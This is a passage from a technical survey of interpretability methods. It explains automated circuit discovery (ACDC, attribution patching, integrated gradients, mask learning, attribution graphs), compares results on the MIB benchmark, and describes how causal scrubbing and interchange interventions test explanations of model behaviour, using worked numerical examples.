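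The cost is manageable. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, one-pass simulation on 100 short texts would cost about $1,000 for the 14,336 neurons of a Llama layer, with two descriptions per neuron, and about $1,200 for an SAE with 32,768 features. Writing the descriptions would cost extra.

The choice of texts could change the result. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability is most useful when a model behaves unexpectedly, and suggests testing Goodfire's descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, and patterns the model must learn from the prompt. Neuron descriptions that worked on ordinary web text but failed on jailbreaks would be of little use to an auditor. The SAE should be tested on the same texts, since it could fail on them too.

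inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test whether 90% of neuron poles have one main job, a smaller question that may be answered sooner. To be convincing, the study should fix the definition of "one job" and the activation threshold in advance, and its raters should label SAE features and random directions without knowing which is which.

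## Finding a circuit automatically

Circuit-finding programs search for the neurons, features or attention heads that work together to produce a particular behaviour, and for the connections between them. Describing each unit separately doesn't provide this information. A person still has to set up the search. The programs differ mainly in how they work out the effect of cutting a connection.

A convenient example is the "John and Mary" task that Wang and colleagues analysed by hand, known as indirect object identification (IOI).

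### Setting up the search

The procedure follows the workflow that Conmy and colleagues identified in earlier manual studies:

1. Choose a behaviour that the model performs reliably.
2. Pair each ordinary ("clean") prompt with a corrupted one that should lead to a different answer.
3. Choose a metric for how strongly the model shows the behaviour.
4. Choose the units, which also determine the possible edges.
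5. Search, by testing or estimating how much each edge matters.
6. Prune the edges that matter little, along with any that no longer lie on a path from the input to the output.

The corrupted prompt strongly affects the result, because an edge can only matter if its value differs between the two runs. One option for IOI is to use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Another is to change only the repeated name, so that Mary gives the drink and the right answer becomes "John". The original and corrupted prompts then open with the same two names, so a component that only registers those names has the same value in both runs and is left out of the circuit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, stresses that the corrupted prompt partly defines the task.

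The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, because most methods compare activations position by position. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, by default discards pairs that don't line up. Requirements like this can eliminate a lot of data. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), looked for the circuit that leads a model to expect a living agent after "The victim was examined by the" but not after "The victim was blinded by the". They generated 20,000 pairs, of which a language model judged 16,305 plausible. Of these, 9,532 lined up in all four models they studied, and each model gave the expected preference on fewer than half of those. Since many nouns could follow, their metric was the average logit of several hundred nouns for people minus that of several hundred inanimate nouns.

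For IOI, the usual metric is the logit difference that Wang and colleagues used. The main alternative is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's next-token probabilities P and the circuit's probabilities Q:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P ln(P/Q)

If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.8 and "John" 0.2, while the circuit gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it also penalises a circuit that does the task better than the model. The logit difference doesn't penalise such a circuit. For example, GPT-2 small has "negative" heads that make the right name less likely. Removing them raises the logit difference, so a search that only avoids lowering it will discard them, although they are part of how the model computes its answer.

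Smaller units give a more detailed circuit but many more edges. Conmy and colleagues used the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, and split each head's input into the query and key, which set the attention weights, and the value, which the head copies. Each of these inputs, each MLP and the final output can receive an edge from the embedding and from every earlier head and MLP. This gives 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the final output. Without the split, the total falls from about 32,500 to about 11,600.

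### ACDC: cutting one edge at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tests the incoming edges one at a time. It replaces an edge's value with its value from the corrupted run, runs the model, and measures the KL divergence from the full model. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge. Otherwise it restores the edge.

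Suppose heads A and B feed the output, an earlier head C feeds A, and τ is 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| Edge tested | Divergence before | Divergence without the edge | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to output | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Remove |
| A to output | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.86 | Keep |
| C to A | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Keep |

The circuit runs from C to A to the output. Each comparison uses the current graph, so small increases in divergence can add up. Ten removals that each add 0.09 would all pass, and the final circuit would have a divergence of 0.9.

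Redundant edges cause a different problem. Let two heads send x and y to a neuron that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The signals x and y are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the result is 1 if either signal is 1. ACDC tests x first and removes it because the result doesn't change. Removing y as well would lower the result to 0, so ACDC keeps y. If it had tested y first, it would have kept x instead. Both circuits reproduce the behaviour, but neither shows that the model has a backup. Conmy and colleagues built this example into a toy transformer, and ACDC recovered only one of the two heads. The order of testing also affected their results on a real two-layer model.

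GPT-2 small's IOI circuit has this kind of redundancy in its backup heads. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main name-copying heads and 0.74 for their backups. When they held later components at their clean values so that these could not compensate, the main heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. A ranking based on patching each part separately would therefore have put the backups first.

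ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to a circuit that researchers had already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges as Conmy and colleagues encoded it, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them.

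That run also used a suitable threshold, which is hard to choose without a published circuit for comparison. Across all thresholds, the AUC for separating the circuit's edges from the rest was 0.85 when ACDC used KL divergence. With the task's own metric, which the 68-edge run used, the AUC was 0.46, no better than guessing. On IOI, the AUC was 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the logit difference.

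For IOI, ACDC took eight minutes on one A100 GPU with unsplit heads and 50 prompts. It returned nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. It missed the negative heads, which it recovered only at a much lower threshold. That threshold kept 443 edges and added heads that the manual study had not documented. Larger runs sometimes took several hours. ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and bigger models have more edges and slower passes.

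### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these experiments with an estimate. If an edge has the value e on the clean prompt and e′ on the corrupted one, then patching it changes the metric m by roughly

(e′ − e) · ∂m/∂e

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in activation by the rate at which the metric changes with that activation on the clean run. It then ranks the edges by the absolute value of this score and keeps the top k.

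EAP is fast because each component's input is the sum of all earlier outputs, so the same gradient applies to a small change in any of them. One backward pass gives this gradient for every component, and each edge then needs only the dot product of the gradient and the change in the earlier output. If a head's output changes by (−2, 1) and the gradient at the next component's input is (0.5, −0.3), the dot product is −1 − 0.3 = −1.3, an estimated fall of 1.3 in the logit difference. EAP takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges there are.

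EAP had a higher AUC than ACDC on two of the three tasks Syed and colleagues tried, even though its individual estimates were poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects, and on average were about twice as large as those effects. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) argues that EAP succeeds because finding a circuit depends more on ranking the edges correctly than on estimating the sizes of their effects. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then running ACDC on the edges that remain. This combination did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

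EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. On the clean run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient, and therefore every estimate, is zero.

The same failure can affect a single edge under any metric. Suppose an edge has value e and the logit difference is 4 × min(e, 1), which rises to 4 at e = 1 and then stays there. If e is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching the edge lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. But the curve is flat at e = 3, which researchers call saturation, so the gradient is 0 and EAP estimates no effect.

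### Integrated gradients

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. With five points in the example above, e takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 4 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. Using 300 points would give −3.96, which is closer to the true effect of −4.

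One common version mixes the input embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions and runs the whole model on each mixture (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). The other mixes activations inside the model, one layer at a time. With the five steps Mueller and colleagues use, mixing inputs takes about five passes, while mixing activations in a 32-layer model takes about 160.

Mixing inputs also helps with redundancy, at least in the toy example with x and y. EAP gives both edges a score of zero because the neuron is in its flat region when both signals are 1. If x and y rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each edge gets half the credit and both stay in the circuit.

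Several variants change the gradient or the path. RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses to find neuron circuits, also works for edges between heads and MLPs. EAP-GP follows a curved path that is meant to avoid flat regions. Seth and colleagues report that it takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG, while Punzo and colleagues report about five times as much. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction.

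### From scores to a circuit

To turn a list of edge scores into a circuit, researchers must decide how many edges to keep. Punzo and colleagues increased the number until the circuit recovered 85% of the gap in the metric between corrupted and clean prompts. This took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. A different cut-off would give circuits of different sizes, so a model's "animacy circuit" partly reflects this choice.

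The result also depends on whether the ranking uses the sign of the scores. Ranking by absolute size includes edges that work against the behaviour, such as those from IOI's negative heads, while ranking by signed score leaves them out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two for attention heads on five tasks and three models, using a faithfulness score that gives extra weight to small circuits. EAP scored 0.53 with signs and 0.43 without. Signed scores are suited to finding the parts that support an answer, but a full account of how the model reaches it needs the opposing parts too.

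### Learning which edges to keep

Patching and attribution score edges separately, but the effect of removing two edges may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Mask-learning methods consider many edges together. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, by Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), gives each edge a number z between 0 and 1 and lets it carry the mixture

z · (clean value) + (1 − z) · (corrupted value)

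The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the z's, and in simplified form it minimises

KL(model, circuit) + λ · Σ z

The first term favours a circuit that behaves like the model, and the second favours few edges. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the program rounds each z to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues applied the method to CodeLlama, a model with 13 billion parameters.

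Masks do not solve the redundancy problem. In the toy neuron, keeping only x gives the same output as keeping both x and y, with a penalty that is lower by λ, so training favors dropping one. Conmy and colleagues found that an older mask method also recovered only one of the two heads, along with several irrelevant parts. Mask training can also be unstable, and each new circuit size normally requires another run.

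*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) avoids the repeated runs. At each training step, the method picks a random circuit size k and adjusts the mask so that its values add up to k. Each unit's score is therefore learned across many circuit sizes, and one run produces a complete ranking. Because k is uniformly random, half the steps train circuits that contain more than half of the units. Drawing k on a logarithmic scale instead improved small circuits but somewhat worsened performance over the full range of sizes.

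### Keeping token positions apart

In the methods so far, an edge between two heads usually represents that connection at every token, which can hide what the circuit does. Suppose an edge adds 0.5 to the logit difference at "Mary" and subtracts 0.5 at the second "John". The total is zero, so a search that adds up the effects will discard an edge that matters at both positions.

*Position-Aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., ACL 2025) scores each token position separately. Edges in its circuits can also run between positions, because attention heads move information from one token to another. A circuit for IOI can therefore distinguish a head that reads the repeated name from one that reads the name to be copied.

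Positions are easy to compare when every prompt follows the same template, but in varied text the seventh token may be a name in one prompt and a verb in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide each prompt into spans by role, such as "first name" or "repeated name", and can have a language model label them. Poor labels would again group tokens that have different roles.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the position-aware version as giving more faithfulness per edge. It also compares the top 200 edges from this method with the top 200 from a version that uses a different attribution rule. On average, the two lists shared about 118 edges, or 42% of all the edges that appeared in either list. This overlap is far above chance, but the other 82 or so edges in each list depend on the attribution rule.

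### Circuits made of learned features

A circuit of attention heads shows where a computation happens, but each head may do many things. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), instead uses SAE features as nodes, so that a node can have a description such as "plural nouns". At each chosen point in the model, the method adds the SAE's reconstruction error back as a separate term, which leaves the model's output unchanged. It then estimates each feature's effect with attribution patching or integrated gradients, keeps the features above a threshold, and repeats the process for the edges between them. A person can read the circuit and remove features that should not be there, as Marks and colleagues did with a classifier that partly relied on gender to guess people's professions.

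The error also gets a score. If the features at one layer have a combined estimated effect of −3 and the error has −1, a quarter of the estimated effect passes through the error, which nobody can describe. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream badly damaged the model's performance, so these errors are not just noise.

Features may also be poor units for some tasks. In another part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units isolate a single concept, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. On science questions in Gemma 2 2B, selected SAE features isolated the concept 70% of the time on average across layers, while selected dimensions of the original activation did so 82% of the time.

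*Circuit Tracing* (2025), by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces attribution graphs, which use transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from its input using sparse features, so it can stand in for the layer. In Anthropic's version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that and all later MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with these features and call the result a replacement model.

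The method builds a graph for one prompt by holding the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model, and adding error terms so that the output matches the original model's exactly. The paths between features are then linear, so each feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight to another feature's input. In an invented example based on the Dallas question, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 3 from a Texas feature, 1 from a feature for capitals and 1 from an error term. Pruning removes the small contributions, and a person groups the remaining features into steps.

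One fifth of the input in this example is unexplained, and the trace stops at an error term because it has no incoming edges. Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out why a head attended where it did. This omission is serious for IOI because much of the circuit Wang and colleagues found directs attention away from "John". A graph with fixed attention could show that a head copied "Mary" without showing why it attended to "Mary" rather than "John".

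The replacement model can also differ from the original. Without the error terms, Anthropic's largest replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original about half the time. Even when the outputs match, the transcoder may compute them differently from the MLP, so researchers check important steps by intervening in the original model. In a companion paper, Anthropic reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs are therefore good for forming detailed hypotheses about single prompts, but they don't explain a behaviour in general.

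### How the methods rank on MIB

MIB compares circuit-finding methods on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It measures the faithfulness of circuits that contain between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, where 1 again stands for the full model. From the resulting curve, Mueller and colleagues compute two scores:

- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, so higher is better.
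- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better.

A perfect method would have a CMD of 0 and a CPR of about 1. If the faithfulness of a random ranking stays at 0 until the circuit has half the edges and then rises steadily to 1, its CPR is 0.25 and its CMD is 0.75. CPR has no upper limit, because a circuit without the opposing parts can favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

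The table gives CMD on IOI. The last column gives the AUC, where higher is better, on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known IOI circuit.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
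| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixed activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Circuits made of whole nodes do badly partly because MIB counts all of a node's outgoing edges towards the circuit's size. Exact patching's poor results on Qwen and the known circuit are more surprising. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for exact patching because it is so slow, and it also tests each edge separately. EAP-IG with mixed inputs did best overall in their study, though not on every task. For Llama on the hardest science questions, plain EAP did better, with a CMD of 0.18 compared with 0.22 and 0.37 for the two versions of EAP-IG.

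A public competition in 2025 produced modest improvements. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that averaging three attribution methods and edge pruning raised CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. This method's CMD was about as good as EAP-IG's on most tasks but much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama.

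In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the edge version of Matryoshka attribution led MIB's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. At 5.6, the circuits favour the right answer several times as strongly as the full model does. Their average CMD, the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, must therefore be at least 4.6, which is far worse than that of a random ranking. The method's training maximised the logit difference, which encourages this overshoot. The circuits are useful for locating parts that support an answer, but they are a poor model of how the whole network behaves.

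Arora and colleagues also criticise CPR for rewarding overshoot and giving little weight to small circuits. They propose a measure based on how often a circuit still favours the right answer, with more weight on small circuits. On that measure, their method scored higher than integrated gradients or slightly lower, depending on the units.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the node version of Matryoshka attribution against their own method, JuntaLearner, which patches components in sets and gradually shrinks the sets. Across MIB's twelve model-task combinations, CMD averaged 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot.

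Exact patching is still competitive when the units are attention heads. On the faithfulness score that favours small circuits, exact patching and JuntaLearner with its standard settings both averaged 0.59, Matryoshka attribution 0.58, signed EAP 0.53 and signed EAP-IG 0.48. On the slowest task with Llama 3.1 8B, exact patching took 97 minutes and JuntaLearner about 15. An hour and a half is acceptable for a single behaviour, so someone who needs only a list of heads can often patch them directly. For edges, it is reasonable to start with EAP-IG and then patch the highest-ranked edges exactly. A good faithfulness score doesn't establish that the result is the right circuit.

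| Method | Cost | Accuracy | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | One forward pass per edge | CMD on IOI of 0.02 for GPT-2 small, 0.49 for Qwen | Overlooks redundant edges |
| ACDC | One forward pass per edge tested | AUC on IOI of 0.87 with KL divergence, 0.59 with logit difference | Keeps one of two redundant edges; sensitive to threshold, metric and order |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass | CMD on IOI of 0.03 for GPT-2 small, 0.15 for Qwen | Misses saturated edges; cannot use KL divergence |
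| EAP-IG, mixed inputs | About five times EAP | CMD on IOI of 0.03 for GPT-2 small, 0.02 for Qwen | Inexact with few steps; weaker than EAP on some tasks |
| Edge Pruning and other masks | A training run per circuit size, with high memory use | CMD on IOI of 0.03 for both models (UGS) | Unstable training; drops redundant edges |
| Matryoshka attribution | One training run for all sizes | Highest CPR on MIB, 5.6 | Circuits overshoot the full model |
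| Position-aware EAP | Like EAP, with many more edges to score | More faithfulness per edge than EAP | Depends on matching token roles across prompts |
| Sparse feature circuits | Gradient passes, plus SAEs for every layer | Limited by the SAEs | Part of the effect passes through error terms |
| Attribution graphs | Training transcoders, then one graph per prompt | Satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts | Error terms; attention left unexplained; replacement may work differently |

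## Testing a proposed explanation by causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation that a person or program has already proposed for how a model produces a behaviour. For example, ACDC might return nine attention heads, and a researcher might then guess what each one computes. Causal scrubbing checks this guess by swapping activations between inputs wherever the guess implies that a swap should make no difference, then measuring how much worse the model performs.

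Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They wanted a standard test because researchers had been designing new ablations for each project. Those ablations could show which parts of a model matter, but usually not what information those parts carry.

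### What a hypothesis consists of

The researcher chooses a dataset and a behaviour to explain, usually the model's average loss on that dataset. The hypothesis then has three parts:

1. **The model's computational graph.** It must give the same output as the model on every input in the dataset, but researchers can redraw it. They might write the final residual stream as a sum with one term per attention head, for example.
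2. **An interpretation graph.** This is a simpler graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
3. **A correspondence.** This matches each node of the interpretation to a node of the model. Parts of the model with no match are unimportant under the hypothesis.

The correspondence implies only that if the interpretation gives a node the same value on two inputs, the model's activations at the matching node should be interchangeable. It doesn't specify how an activation encodes that value.

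### The algorithm, with an example

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and note its correct answer.
2. Start at the output. Draw a second input on which the interpretation gives the same output as on the reference.
3. For each important part that feeds the output, draw another input on which the interpretation gives that part the same value as on the input from step 2.
4. For the unimportant parts that feed the output, draw any input at random and use their activations on it.
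5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever feeds each important part, until the model's own inputs are reached.
6. Run the stitched-together computation and calculate its loss against the reference's correct answer.
7. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the losses.

Suppose a model receives three dice rolls and answers whether either of the first two is above 3. Parts A, B and C each read one die, and a final part combines their outputs. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first die is above 3, B represents the same for the second, the answer is yes if either is, and C doesn't matter. One pass could go like this:

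| Part | The input must have | Input drawn | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | No restriction | 5, 2, 6 | Correct answer is yes |
| Output | The answer yes | 1, 6, 3 | First die low, second die high |
| A | A low first die | 2, 5, 5 | A's activation for a 2 |
| B | A high second die | 3, 4, 1 | B's activation for a 4 |
| C | No restriction | 6, 6, 2 | C's activation for a 2 |

The final part receives "low" from A and "high" from B, and outputs yes. This is correct for the reference, although the computation used none of the reference's own rolls. If the hypothesis is right, the model's output is correct every time.

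A wrong hypothesis might say that only the first die matters. The procedure then draws B's input at random. If the first die in the reference is high, the answer is always right. If the first die is low, the answer depends on a random second die and is wrong half the time. The overall error rate is therefore 25%.

### The share of loss recovered

To put such results on a common scale, Chan and colleagues use the same kind of measure as the share of loss recovered for SAEs, but with a different baseline:

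loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

where the random loss comes from shuffling the model's outputs among the inputs. If the random loss is 3.0, the scrubbed loss 1.4 and the original loss 1.0, the hypothesis recovers 1.6/2.0, or 80%. In the dice example, the correct answer is yes three quarters of the time, so shuffling gives an error rate of 2 × ¾ × ¼ = 37.5%. The wrong hypothesis recovers (37.5 − 25)/37.5, or a third.

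The result can exceed 100% or be negative, and Chan and colleagues treat it as a way to compare hypotheses rather than a true fraction. It also depends heavily on the baseline, as their second case study shows.

### Balanced parentheses

The first case study was a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Based on earlier work, the researchers believed it ran two tests. The count test checks for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The horizon test reads from right to left and checks that opening parentheses never outnumber closing ones. The string ")(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test.

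On randomly generated strings, the model's loss was 0.0003, and shuffling raised it to 4.30.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads run the count test and a third runs the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first parenthesis is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| As in row 2, and the count heads rely on a particular first-layer head | 0.55 | 88% |
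| As in row 2, and the horizon head combines separate checks at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| As in row 4, with a more accurate account of what each check measures | 0.68 | 84% |
| The detailed accounts of both tests together | 1.22 | 72% |

The second row corrects a mistake in the first. But 88% would not have looked wrong, because strings that pass the count test usually start with an opening parenthesis. The researchers knew what to change only because they had already studied the heads in another way.

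More specific hypotheses mostly scored lower because they permit more swaps, which gives small errors more chances to affect the result. In the fourth row, the procedure draws a separate input for each of up to 40 positions, and a sign of imbalance at any one of them can make the model answer "unbalanced". If 5% of the draws carried such a sign by mistake, 87% of 40-character strings would contain at least one.

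In a control experiment for the third row, the researchers gave the count heads the first-layer head's output from a random string. The hypothesis still recovered 84%, compared with 88%. The difference is larger than the sampling error, but the result suggests caution about high scores, because a hypothesis can evidently score above 80% without the part that is supposed to supply the count.

### Induction heads

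The second case study concerned induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. If "Dursley" has appeared before and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head attends to "ley", the token that followed "urs" last time, and makes the model more likely to predict it. In the standard account, an earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it. The induction head's key comes from this previous-token head, while its query and value come directly from the token embeddings.

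Chan and colleagues tested this on two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. They used only text ending in tokens after which induction tends to be useful. The original loss was 0.160, and replacing the heads' activations with those from another text raised it to 0.213. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 difference.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
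| All first-layer heads contribute, through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Queries and keys use the full output of four first-layer heads | 91% |
| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token; keys as in row 3 | 86% |
| As in row 5, but the previous-token head may behave differently around certain words and punctuation | 89% |

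The standard account's claims about the query, key and value recovered 51%, 79% and 90% when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. Testing each claim alone would therefore have made the account look much better than it was. The fourth version scored highest, partly because it leaves four heads unexplained. The last two versions scored a few points lower but describe more of what those heads do.

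These scores can't be compared with those for parentheses, because the baseline removes only the induction heads. Suppose the baseline had instead shuffled the model's outputs and given a loss of 5. The standard account, whose scrubbed loss was about 0.194, would then have recovered (5 − 0.194)/(5 − 0.160), or over 99%. Anyone reporting loss recovered should therefore also give the raw losses.

### False hypotheses that pass

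*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. In one test, a program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scored a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The correct hypothesis had a scrubbed loss of zero, and the loss rose as the proposed order became more wrong.

Other false hypotheses passed because their errors cancelled. One program added up a list whose last number was either 1 or −1, then mistakenly added 2, so its answer was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the last number doesn't matter. Scrubbing that number leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

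Looking at the loss on each input would expose this mistake. Squaring the errors would also expose it in this case, raising the average from 4 to 6. The problem is more likely when the model performs poorly, because a swap then has more room to improve an answer by accident.

Averages have an advantage because, as Chan and colleagues point out, comparing every output would require a hypothesis to explain noise in the model too, even if the noise has nothing to do with why the model performs well. A sensible compromise is to report both the average loss and the loss on each input.

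A hypothesis can even supply information that the model lacks. In an example by Chan and colleagues, a model has to guess a bit that it cannot compute. In easy mode, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. The model guesses in easy mode and answers "I don't know" in hard mode, earning an average of 0.25 points across the two modes. The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode.

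When the reference is a hard question with the answer 1, scrubbing can draw any input on which the hypothesised output is 1. Half of these are easy questions on which the model guessed 1. The scrubbed model therefore gets half the hard questions right without any wrong guesses, and its average score rises to about 2.6. A score that far above the original would look suspicious, but a smaller gain of this kind could hide a missing mechanism elsewhere.

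In a milder case, from the parentheses study, splitting the input at each position into terms drawn from different strings raised the recovered loss from 77% to 84%, although a more specific hypothesis should not recover more. The mixing had diluted misleading signals, so Chan and colleagues did not accept the gain as evidence for the hypothesis.

They suggest letting an adversary restrict the swaps, for instance by requiring all the terms to come from one string, which would bring the score back to 77%. More generally, the adversary would look for extra details that change the score. The proposal is incomplete because nobody knows how to combine two hypotheses that redraw the model's graph in incompatible ways.

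### Vague hypotheses and the choice of data

The hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no swaps, so it always recovers 100% of the model's performance but explains nothing. Treating a large part of the model as one node is a less obvious form of the same problem. If the interpretation is "this part sorts the list", causal scrubbing doesn't test which sorting algorithm the part uses. To test that, the researcher has to divide the node into the algorithm's steps.

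Redrawing the graph creates a similar loophole. The online appendix, *Causal scrubbing*, notes that one permitted redrawing replaces the whole model with a table of its outputs. It presents the method as a check on whether an interpretation is faithful, not whether it is mechanistic. The score therefore means little unless the reader also knows how much the hypothesis specifies.

The dataset also limits the test. If no two inputs share the value that a node is supposed to represent, there is nothing to swap. If two features nearly always occur together, mistaking one for the other has little effect on the result, as with the opening parenthesis. Two algorithms that agree on every test input may still differ on new ones, which matters if the aim is to predict a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations.

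### Labour and computing cost

Writing a hypothesis takes a lot of work because the researcher has to decide how to divide the model, which parts share a random input, and what value each important part represents. Chan and colleagues found that this work usefully exposed gaps in their understanding, but it also makes the method slow to apply to a new behaviour.

The computation can also grow quickly, because every path through the interpretation gets its own inputs. An interpretation with ten layers of two nodes, where each node feeds both nodes in the next layer, has 1,024 paths to the output. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, in *A comparison of causal scrubbing*, suggest following only a random sample of the paths, but they don't know how much this would weaken the test.

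### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a closely related test. An interchange intervention makes the same swap in the model and in the interpretation, then compares their outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the outputs agree.

In the dice example, the answer for a roll of 2, 1, 4 is no. If we replace part A's activation with the one from a roll that starts with a 5, the answer should change to yes under the correct hypothesis. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because it only makes swaps that leave the interpretation's values unchanged. Interchange interventions can make it, so they can also test whether the model's answer changes when it should.

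IIA needs a baseline too. Suppose we test the wrong hypothesis that only the first die matters by swapping A between random pairs of rolls. If the new first die is high, the model and the interpretation both output yes. If it is low, they agree only when the second die is also low. The IIA is 75%, the same as their rate of agreement without any swap.

Interchange interventions are a practical way to test for causal abstraction, a stricter relation between a model and an interpretation. Causal abstraction requires a translation from the model's activations to the interpretation's values. Intervening on the model and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the interpretation. This must hold at every node, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) checks only the output. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises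 IIA for ignoring the interpretation's internal variables and mechanisms.

Jenner and colleagues found that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects:

- Causal scrubbing accepts the hypothesis that everything matters, which interchange interventions can reject.
- Causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in one run. If A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both feed the output, there are three paths, and each can have its own input. Ordinary swaps at B and C can mix only two inputs in the output.
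- Both methods can accept an interpretation with invented mechanisms, as long as these don't affect the output. Full causal abstraction would reject it.
- Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses, so errors can cancel. IIA checks each output.

Jenner and colleagues also consider locally consistent abstractions, which check one computational step at a time. This takes much less computation and detects invented mechanisms, but if the model contains two copies of a mechanism, an explanation that mentions only one may pass. They expect the methods to agree often in practice. For a small hypothesis, using both causal scrubbing and interchange interventions seems worth the extra effort.

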